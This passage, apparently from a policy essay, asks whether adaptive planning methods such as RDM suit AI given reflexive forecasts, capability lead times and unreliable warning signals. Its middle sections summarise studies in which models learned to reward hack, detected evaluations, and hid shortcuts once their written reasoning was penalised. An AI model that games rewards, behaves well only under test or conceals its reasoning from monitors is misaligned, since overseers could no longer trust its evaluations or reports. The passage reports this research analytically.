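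If the condition fails, retraining may never reach a correct forecast, even if one exists. Suppose a health agency forecasts that an outbreak has probability *F*, and responds so vigorously that the true probability becomes 1 − *F*. A forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But if the agency first forecasts 0.9, the true probability is 0.1. It then forecasts 0.1, which raises the true probability to 0.9, so its forecasts keep alternating between 0.9 and 0.1.

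A stable forecast can also score badly. In the chip example, the forecast of 0.5 is stable, and its squared error is 0.25 whether or not a shortage happens. If the forecaster announces 0 instead, the true chance of a shortage falls to 0.2. Her squared error is then 1 in one year out of five and 0 in the other four, so it averages only 0.2. Announcing 1 gives the same average, because the shortage then happens in four years out of five. The only forecast that matches the true chance therefore has the worst score of any she could publish. Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models must lie close together when the reaction to the forecast is weak enough, but here the reaction is fairly strong.

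Her score does not depend on whether she causes shortages or prevents them. Buyers would much prefer that she announce 0, though that would be false. Announcing 0 also wouldn't work for long, because buyers promised no shortage would still meet one about every five years. They would stop believing her, and the reaction she relied on would change.

### Calibrated forecasts by chance

In a 2025 paper, Perdomo proved a stronger result on Morgenstern's problem than those of 1954. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, events to which she gives a 30 percent chance happen 30 percent of the time. Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find calibrated forecasts efficiently, even if the reaction to them is discontinuous. She doesn't need to know the reaction beforehand, but she must observe many cases and be willing to choose between announcements at random.

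In the cyberattack example, suppose the forecaster chooses at random between two forecasts, announcing 49.9 percent four times in seven and 50 percent the other three. An attack follows 80 percent of the 49.9 percent forecasts and 10 percent of the 50 percent forecasts, so attacks follow half of all her forecasts. Anyone who treats 49.9 and 50 as the same will find her forecasts calibrated. But her random choice now determines whether the country gets emergency controls.

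Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. In his example, the true chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50 percent and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50 percent and a number just above it is calibrated, but gives her readers no more information than a coin toss. Her average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Announcing either 0 or 100 percent would have reduced it to 0.01.

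The result is less relevant to the largest questions about AI because it requires many cases. The forecaster's remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so she needs a hundred times as many to cut it to a tenth. A hospital can collect data on thousands of patients, but the first arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) can happen only once.

### Forecasting each action separately

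Planners can avoid the cyberattack problem more simply by publishing two forecasts. The chance of an attack is 80 percent if the government does not impose controls and 10 percent if it does. Both forecasts stay correct whatever the government decides after reading them.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, make this argument with an example from Covid-19. Suppose officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always works. Then no single forecast can be right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is. They also cite the IPCC's temperature projections, which are conditional on how much pollution the world emits.

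This is a good defence of DMDU, because its analysts already ask conditional questions and don't predict which plan the decision-makers will adopt. The oldest puzzle about reflexive forecasts is that the planner may act on the forecast and so falsify it. DMDU therefore has much less of a problem with this than the predict-first planning it was meant to replace. In a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend asking conditional questions about AI too, such as how AI timelines would differ under different investment or diplomatic policies. They think officials have underused forecasts partly because it is hard to judge from a bare probability whether a given action would change it.

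But conditional forecasts are harder to check. If the government imposes controls, nobody finds out whether the chance without them was 80 percent. An adviser can exploit this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) repeats an example in which one action has a 50 percent chance of a good outcome and another has 25 percent. An adviser who is rewarded for accuracy prefers that the decision-maker choose the second, because its outcome is easier to predict. If he falsely says the first action has a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker chooses the second, and nobody can test the false forecast. Hudson's remedy is a zero-sum competition between two or more advisers, so that none of them benefits from steering the choice. His proof assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption under deep uncertainty.

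### When other people read the analysis

Conditioning a forecast on the planner's action removes only the part of the reaction that passes through the planner. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which things can influence which, a conditional forecast is guaranteed to be correct only when fixing the action cuts every connection between the forecast and the outcome. That condition fails if investors, voters or foreign governments can also read the forecast and affect the outcome.

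A hidden cause can also link a forecast to the event it predicts. Suppose the government imposes controls either because the published forecast is high or because it has secret warnings of an attack. If it imposes controls when the forecast is low, that suggests the warnings were serious, so the chance of an attack given controls depends on the forecast. Planners can avoid being misled by this link if they ask what would happen if they adopted a plan, instead of what usually happens when somebody adopts one.

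They can't avoid the other readers so easily. In the chip shortage example, suppose a government is deciding whether to build a reserve of chips. The reserve costs 5 and a shortage costs 20. Without a reserve, the chance of a shortage is 0.2 + 0.6*F*, as before. A reserve adds supply and reassures buyers, so it lowers the chance to 0.1 + 0.2*F*. If nobody publishes a forecast, buyers behave as if *F* were 0. The table gives the correct forecast for each plan and the total expected cost.

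| | Nothing published | Correct forecast published |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 20% chance, cost 4 | 50% chance, cost 10 |
| Reserve | 10% chance, cost 7 | 12.5% chance, cost 7.5 |

An analyst who studied buyers in years without a public forecast would use the left-hand column and advise against the reserve. If the government then published her analysis, including the chances of a shortage, the right-hand column would apply and the reserve would be the better choice. She would have recommended the wrong plan even though her forecasts were conditional on the plan.

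The analyst can fix this by making publication part of the plan, so that she compares four options instead of two. She would find that building nothing and publishing nothing is cheapest. That may not be possible for a public agency that has to explain its spending, and it fails if somebody else publishes a forecast. She could instead report the chance of a shortage under each plan, with and without stockpiling by buyers. Those forecasts would be correct again. But to choose a plan, the government would still need some idea of how likely stockpiling was under each, and publication changes that likelihood.

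DMDU has a partial advantage here because its analysts usually report the conditions under which a plan fails instead of probabilities. "The plan fails if buyers stockpile" gives people less of a forecast to believe than "there is a 50 percent chance of a shortage", though it could still prompt some of them to stockpile.

### Moore's law and forecasts of AGI

The best-known reflexive forecast in computing is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every two years. It began as a description of a trend, but by 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association was using it as the baseline for a shared plan, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their spending. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that such a trend "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know that they will fall behind if they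 don't keep up with it.

Chip makers could fulfil the prophecy only while physics and engineering allowed it. If the industry had agreed on a doubling every month, nobody could have kept up. Within those limits, such a target may determine when companies develop a technology, and perhaps which of several they develop.

Sarma and colleagues think forecasts of AGI have similar effects. Forecasts of early arrival can attract money and talent and may speed up development, though they also make regulation seem more urgent. Forecasts of late arrival may reduce investment or make people complacent. A shared timeline can also help people coordinate safety research and new rules. But forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated.

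The report describes how these effects could work but does not measure them. In its list of evidence, Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signals about timelines, because it shows what the industry believes. But if optimistic forecasts drive funding, a forecaster who treats that funding as independent support for an early date is partly counting the forecasts twice. The extra money may still bring AGI closer, because it pays for chips and researchers.

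A forecast's influence probably depends on who reads it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, influence those events most when a price is public, credible and lasting, and when its readers are trying to coordinate. Donors and party officials respond to such prices much more than ordinary voters do. After Joe Biden's poor debate in June 2024, Polymarket's price for a Trump victory rose by 11 cents on the dollar, but only 2 cents of that rise remained four hours later. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, a rise of the same size lasted. Nechepurenko infers that the second rise had more influence, but he did not measure what anybody did in response, and he works for a company, so this is weak evidence. Forecasts of AGI seem to fit his conditions, since a fairly small number of investors, executives and officials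 read them and decide where very large sums go.

### The reception of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is a natural test case. It describes an American company that uses AI to automate its own research while racing a Chinese rival. In one ending the race continues and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other the Americans slow down in time. The authors said they were trying to predict events accurately and were not recommending the race.

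The scenario reached people who could affect the outcome. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. So someone who reads a warning about a race can still worry about losing it. But American officials had worried about China for years, and one interview is not enough to show that the scenario changed Vance's mind in either direction.

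Some critics thought it would do harm. Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that it made frightening outcomes more likely by making them look unavoidable. The second ending partly answers this objection because it gives readers a conditional forecast, with disaster if the race goes on and survival if the leaders slow down. But the less readers believe that the leaders will slow down, the less this helps, and someone who thinks a slowdown is hopeless will read the scenario as a single prediction of disaster.

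Sarma and colleagues report that by late 2025 Kokotajlo had shifted his own estimate from about 2027, the date in the title, to about 2030. They take this as a healthy sign that forecasters respond to evidence. The shift does not show that the scenario defeated itself, which would require identifying companies or governments that slowed down because they had read it.

### A prediction rule that became more accurate

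Experiments can separate causes that the history of one scenario can't. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered participants two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were already fixed when people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet in the first study, 41 percent took only box B when told that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined the box's contents.

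There was no real prediction. In a later study of 201 people over five rounds, the "AI" made the same prediction for each participant in every round. It predicted that some would take only box B and that the rest would take both. Its accuracy across the two groups rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although the rule never changed. Anyone tracking its results might have concluded that the system was learning.

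Naito and Shirado call this pattern consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payoffs can explain part of it. The improvement came from the group whose AI always predicted that they would take both boxes. Those participants found box B empty round after round, so many of them started taking the dollar in box A as well. The prediction influenced them through the money it controlled, whether or not they believed it. Participants' average estimate of its accuracy stayed at about 58 percent throughout. Predictions by real institutions work this way too, as when a bank's prediction affects a borrower mostly through the interest rate. Belief plays a larger part in another result. After five wrong predictions in a row, 31 percent of that group still took only box B in the last round, twice the share in an earlier study's random condition.

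### Text about AI as training data

Forecasts about AI also reach AI systems themselves. Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet, including decades of stories and warnings about machines that deceive their makers. A model that learns from this text how AI systems behave might then behave that way. As with Grünbaum's gun, this would not require anyone to believe the forecast.

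Researchers at Anthropic tested a narrow version of the idea in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing the intended task. The researchers trained models on invented documents claiming that Anthropic's Claude models often reward hack. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples to copy. The models still became more likely to reward hack, although standard training afterwards removed the most blatant cases.

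*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), by Tice and colleagues, tested the idea from the start of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about AI behaviour. Extra text about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, but extra text about well-behaved AI improved their behaviour by more, reducing their misalignment score from 45 to 9 percent. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

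These experiments show that such text can change a model, whereas no one has shown that *AI 2027* affected governments. They are weaker evidence about the effect of any particular warning, because the researchers added large amounts of text written for the purpose and used models far smaller than the leading ones, and a single report is a tiny part of what a leading model learns from. Developers can also remove such text from the training data or add other text to balance it. That makes more sense than having researchers stop publishing warnings, because people need to read them too.

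## Whether adaptive plans can keep up: warning signals and lead times

A warning is useful only if there is time to act on it. The town with the tide gauge may have decades between the water reaching the mark on the gauge and the first serious flood. The argument against applying the town's methods to AI assumes, among other things, that there is far less time with AI, so a plan that waits for signposts will respond too late.

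### The lead-time condition

An adaptive plan works only if

detection time + decision time + building time < time from signpost to harm

Detection time is how long planners take to notice that a signal has reached the agreed mark. Lead time is decision time plus building time. The time on the right-hand side starts when the signal reaches the mark, even if nobody has noticed yet.

Suppose the sea beside a city is rising by 8 millimetres a year, and the city's defences can withstand another 30 centimetres. The defences will then be high enough for 300 ÷ 8 = 37.5 years. If a new barrier takes 25 years to approve and build, the city can spend 12 years checking that the trend is real and still finish in time.

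Now suppose an AI capability doubles every 4 months, and a law to control it takes 24 months to pass and bring into force. The capability doubles six times in those 24 months, which multiplies it by 2⁶ = 64. Lawmakers therefore have to start when it is at 1/64 of the dangerous level, or earlier if they are slow to notice. For a total response time *T* and a doubling time *d*,

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(*T*/*d*)

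The table gives the trigger as a fraction of the dangerous level.

| Doubling time | 3-month response | 12-month response | 24-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1/1.3 | 1/3.3 | 1/11 |
| 4 months | 1/1.7 | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| 2 months | 1/2.8 | 1/64 | 1/4,096 |

The city can wait to start the barrier until the sea has risen a third of the way to the dangerous level. The lawmakers have to start when the capability is below 2 percent of its dangerous level, when many people will reasonably doubt it will ever get there.

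### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR defines it as the length of task an AI agent should complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at software tasks that take an expert two hours.

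METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Progress has since been faster. The newsletter Understanding AI gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 4.7 months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, the rate used in the example above.

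Suppose models become dangerous once they can complete software projects of 160 hours, about four weeks of full-time work. A government that needs 24 months to respond with a law would have to start when models can complete projects 1/64 as long, or 2.5 hours, a level they had passed by August 2025. If it waited until Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, models would reach 160 hours about 15 months later, and the law would take effect nine months after that.

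Even well-informed forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January she predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, with Opus 4.6 already at 12 hours, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

The pace may have risen again. In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI's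 help with the research, and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

These figures come from an index of benchmark scores, and applying them to task lengths assumes that growth in task lengths will speed up in proportion. If it did, a four-month doubling time would become roughly two months, and the trigger for a law with a two-year lead time would fall from 1/64 of the dangerous level to 1/4,096. The plan would then hardly be adaptive, because lawmakers would have to respond to almost any sign of the capability.

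The fastest rates of progress are on tasks whose results a computer can check. The research group Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it might not extend to other work. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on AI's performance in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with a four-month doubling time, real work would trail the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam says the gap is also growing, which would give planners even more time.

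How much longer depends on the danger. Running a company without human help requires a lot of judgement, so the slower rate seems the better guide there. But an attacker can check automatically whether hacking code works, so planners should probably assume the faster rate for cyberattacks.

### How long governments take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028. The first of them will therefore apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. A capability that doubles every four months would grow 16-fold during the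 16-month postponement alone.

Those duties concern how people use AI and had no capability trigger for the Act to miss, but the Act is a fair guide to how long a broad law can take. Narrower rules can be much faster. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 and the ban applied from 2 December 2026, so this rule took about a year at most.

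A government that already has the legal power can skip most of the building stage. The United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip by telling the company that it now needed a licence. Nearly all of the 16 months between the commerce secretary's warning and the restriction were therefore decision time.

Some procedures also exclude distant risks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away. If responding to such a risk takes longer than two years, officials will first assess it too late to respond in time.

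### Why AI signals are harder to read than a tide gauge

A tide gauge measures the water level that causes flooding, its units mean the same thing every year, and measuring the sea doesn't change how it behaves. Most warning signals for AI lack at least one of these advantages.

Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer measure improvement. Developers may also train models on text that happens to contain the test questions, and this contamination raises scores without any gain in skill. A planner who looks only at scores may therefore not know whether they understate or overstate progress.

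Saturation has affected METR's time horizon too. Cotra notes that the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. With a four-month doubling time, that interval spans almost 15 months of progress. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present its November results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they still report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

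METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This is a problem for signposts, because a trigger depends on the level of the horizon. With a four-month doubling time, an error of that size would make the trigger almost five months early or late.

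The time horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A planner who saw the first increase might wrongly expect the second to follow just as quickly.

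Models can also detect when they are being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. This matters most for tests of whether a model will deceive or disobey its users, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass them.

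Developers can make a warning signal unreliable by training against it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally penalised shortcuts in the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Counting only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would therefore have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

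### Thresholds based on computing power

The amount of computing used to train a model seems closer to a tide gauge reading. It is a physical quantity, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, so regulators could be warned before the model exists. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the draft Chinese export controls use the same number as one of their tests.

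But the computing needed to reach a given level of skill keeps falling. In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A threshold at that level would have missed them. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. One such proposal would let researchers publish better training methods, on the assumption that inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs less computing than expected, it might be possible to train it on smaller clusters that nobody monitors.

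A reply to that post points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, not all, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more. If so, a threshold might still catch the first model to reach a new level but miss those that match it a year later. It would work better as an early warning about the leading companies than as a way to stop a capability from spreading.

Regulators could lower the threshold over time. Suppose the computing needed for a given skill falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 10²⁵ to cover models with the same skill, and it would then apply to many more developers. Someone would also have to measure how fast efficiency is improving, which raises the same problems with benchmarks.

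OpenAI's chief scientist proposed basing shared limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. This avoids part of the problem, because a more efficient method that produces a better model also produces a lower loss. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could make a model much more dangerous in that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

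### A threshold that a company may have crossed unnoticed

Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Its history in 2026 illustrates how long detection can take, even for people with unusual access to a company's data.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff about how they used its models. METR (2026) agreed in May that the risk was very low, but criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR asked for evidence that would give earlier warning.

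Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work at the company and almost four months after 15 July. That is long enough for a full doubling at the earlier pace, and perhaps two at the new one.

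METR also judged that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. An early-warning threshold should come well before the danger, so a late reading need not be disastrous if planners allow for the delay. People outside the company have to allow for a longer delay. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include models Anthropic has not released. An analyst who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump and no change in the underlying rate.

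On 10 November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A trigger based on expectations can go off before the capability arrives, which removes the detection delay. But it again depends on a forecast, made by the company that bears the burden if the trigger goes off.

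### Reopening California during Covid-19

Planners have tried adaptive rules on at least one problem that moved faster than AI. In August 2020 California began assigning each county to one of four tiers, based mainly on its rate of new Covid-19 cases. Counties in stricter tiers had to close more businesses. Case numbers were the plan's signposts, and the state already had the power to carry it out.

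At first, California moved a county to a stricter tier of COVID-19 restrictions only after two weeks of bad numbers. In November 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom said that daily cases had doubled in ten days, and the state cut the wait to one week. When cases double every ten days, they grow 2.6-fold in two weeks and 1.6-fold in one, so a county that acted after one week would have about 40% fewer daily cases at that point than if it had waited for two.

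*Reopening California* (Nascimento de Lima, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) used RDM to test 78 reopening plans in a simulated epidemic under a wide range of assumptions. It found that some sensible-looking plans led to more deaths and more days of restrictions than necessary. Plans with a fixed case threshold could do worse than plans whose threshold changed over time. One reason is that the same number of cases causes fewer deaths once the most vulnerable people are vaccinated. A threshold for computing power also has to change, but it must become stricter, because the same amount of computing produces a stronger model each year.

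The published study appeared in October 2021, too late to influence California's tiers, which the state had abandoned four months earlier. Officials had already loosened the case thresholds in March, once they had given 2 million vaccine doses in disadvantaged communities.

During the epidemic, many people stayed at home when cases rose, before officials ordered them to, and many grew tired of restrictions that lasted for months. Officials did not have to predict all of this, because the effects appeared in the case numbers within a few weeks and officials could then adjust the rules. The tiers are evidence that an adaptive plan can work on a fast problem with shifting behaviour, if data arrive often and the government already has the powers to act. An AI company or a rival government, however, can hide its reaction for much longer than a few weeks.

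### Preparing before the signal is clear

Lawmakers can prepare for AI in advance too, by passing a law with the trigger written into it. Suppose drafting and passing the law takes 21 of the 24 months in the earlier example, and bringing it into force takes the other 3. If the law has already been passed, the trigger can be set at 95 hours of work instead of 2.5. Allowing another four months for detection lowers it to about 48 hours, or 14 hours if the doubling time is two months. The shortage of time is therefore a strong objection to plans that start drafting a law after the warning signal, but a much weaker one to plans that already have the response ready.

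Few responses are ready now. Mengesha and colleagues applied a method from defence planning to AI crises and rated whether governments could use various powers and resources quickly enough. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that a government could do so only if it had prepared beforehand. They found the worst gaps in readiness for AI that escapes human control and AI that helps a small group seize power. Some responses to biological and cyber threats could draw on existing institutions. The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings of each, so it is weak evidence about any particular government.

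A trigger written in advance can still fail if people dispute whether AI has reached it. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe. When they did not know where the dangerous threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. The law should therefore name someone to decide whether a trigger has been reached, and that person should be independent of the company whose model is in question, since developers have already weakened their own commitments under competition.

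Early triggers will also produce false alarms, and Mengesha warns that these damage the credibility of a safety rule and create pressure to relax it. The damage is smaller if the first response imposes little burden. A government could begin inspections at an early trigger and save bans or forced delays for a later one.

Using several signals can reduce false alarms as well. Suppose three independent signals each have a 50 percent chance of catching a real danger in time and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If planners act when any signal goes off, they catch 87.5 percent of dangers but have a 27 percent chance of a false alarm. If they wait until two go off, they catch 50 percent, the same as with one signal, but the chance of a false alarm falls below 3 percent. Real AI signals are less independent, because the same contaminated training data can inflate scores on several benchmarks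 at once.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several imperfect signals in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s. They suggest benchmarks with new questions every month and test sets that developers cannot see. Their examples of concrete triggers are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They consider the automation of AI research the most relevant early signal of sudden gains. Companies are best placed to measure it, but may not want to share the results unless their rivals do. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Mengesha warns that without steady funding, such monitoring decays into periodic check-ins that give no early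 warning.

Planners can shorten the analysis too. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their report, while people directed and checked the work. But faster drafting reduces only part of the decision time and does not speed up a vote in parliament or the hiring of inspectors.

Some responses can wait for clear evidence. Sarma and colleagues think governments can adjust their policies for workers after they see effects on jobs and productivity, but should base safety and security measures on what AI can do. Retraining that starts a year late can still help workers, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it for anyone to download.

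## Which parts of the method assume a future that does not respond

The last premise in the argument against using DMDU for AI is that the methods work only if futures stay fixed when the plan changes. That would be a surprising flaw in RDM, because its developers drew on decades of work on war, where the enemy responds.

### Origins in war planning

In the early 1980s RAND invested heavily in computer simulations of combat to guide decisions about weapons and strategy. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force began a voyage of several weeks to the islands. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before the ships arrived. The modellers declined, saying their models provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

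RDM's developers later concluded that the sceptics were wrong to focus on whether a model could predict a war, because a model that cannot may still help a commander decide which ships to bring. The British lost a ship to an anti-ship missile that was more effective than expected. An analyst who had run the simulations with a range of missile accuracies, from poor to excellent, might have found that weakness without knowing the missile's true accuracy.

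Lempert and Popper date RDM to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on Eastern Europe's move from communism to markets, while their colleague Steve Bankes studied how imperfect models could help prepare for the next war instead of the last one. RDM also borrows from assumption-based planning, which RAND developed mainly for the US Army, according to RAND's *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*. RAND therefore did not design RDM for rivers, although its best-known applications are in water. But a method with military origins can still handle opponents badly, and some of RDM's steps are more vulnerable to this problem than others.

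### Steps that allow for a response

In assumption-based planning, analysts search a written plan for load-bearing assumptions, which would make the plan fail if they proved wrong. They then pick out the ones that could plausibly prove wrong during the plan's lifetime. Planners can take shaping actions to make this less likely and hedging actions to prepare for it, and they can watch signposts that show whether it is happening.

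None of this requires a fixed future, and shaping actions assume that the planner can influence what happens. If a government's plan relies on AI companies keeping their promises to pause, the government could make those promises legally binding (a shaping action) or prepare to restrict the companies itself (a hedging action). The main limitation is that analysts can only list the reactions they think of.

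A stress test of a single plan does not need a fixed future either. If strict AI rules would fail whenever a rival doubled its spending, the government should know that, whether or not the rival was reacting to the rules. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) describes a test of Boston's reservoirs that looked for the combinations of temperature and rainfall in which the city would have less than a 95 percent chance of meeting demand in a given year. Climate scientists then had to judge only whether the future would be too dry, instead of forecasting it in detail. A government could similarly ask whether a rival's spending would pass the critical level. But the answer may depend on the plan, so the government would have to ask again for each one.

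An adaptive trigger can work even when people adjust to avoid it, provided it measures the harm itself. Helgeson gives an example from planning for Schiphol, Amsterdam's airport, where a rise of more than 10 percent in aircraft emissions might trigger higher landing fees for dirtier planes. Airlines that kept emissions just below the limit would be doing what the airport wanted. The 2022 US chip rule worked less well because Nvidia could meet its limit on link speed with chips that were still good for training AI.

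### Steps that compare plans

The premise matters more when analysts run every plan against the same futures. Helgeson mentions the standard advice from decision theory to describe possible states of the world so that they do not depend on the decision-maker's action. "The rival speeds up" does not meet this condition if the rival might be reacting to the plan. "The rival speeds up only if the rules are strict" does, because this description of how the rival responds can be true or false before the government chooses.

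The table shows why the description matters. The figures are invented costs to a government choosing between strict and light rules for AI developers.

| | Rival is slow under either rule | Rival is fast under either rule | Rival speeds up only under strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | Cost 25, regret 0 | Cost 70, regret 0 | Cost 70, regret 30 |
| Light rules | Cost 40, regret 15 | Cost 80, regret 10 | Cost 40, regret 0 |

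An analyst who considered only a slow rival and a fast rival would find that strict rules do better in both cases. Adding the third column makes minimax regret favour light rules, whose largest regret is 15. If the rival might instead speed up only under light rules, the largest regret would be 25 for strict rules and 80 for light rules, so minimax regret would favour strict rules. The regret figures are valid in each case, but the choice depends on how the analyst thinks the rival might respond.

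Two plans and two speeds give only four possible response rules, but ten plans and three speeds give 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Analysts therefore need a theory of why the rival responds, so that they can vary a few features of its behaviour instead of listing every rule.

Scenario discovery, the statistical search for the conditions in which a plan fails, can be done for one plan at a time. Helgeson describes a study of water supply in Southern California with 16 uncertain inputs and 24 strategies. The analysts used only three of the inputs to summarise one strategy's failures in two regions, which they called "Soft Landing" and "Rapid Growth". These contained 75 percent of the failures, but 39 percent of the runs inside "Rapid Growth" were successes.

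Helgeson points out that such regions are specific to the plan the analysts started with. They may be a poor guide to another plan, so the analysts have to repeat the search when they revise it. This matters more when people respond, because a revision can change their behaviour as well as the plan's weak points. The California study also defined failure by regret, so a similar study of AI would need rules for how people respond just to identify the failures.

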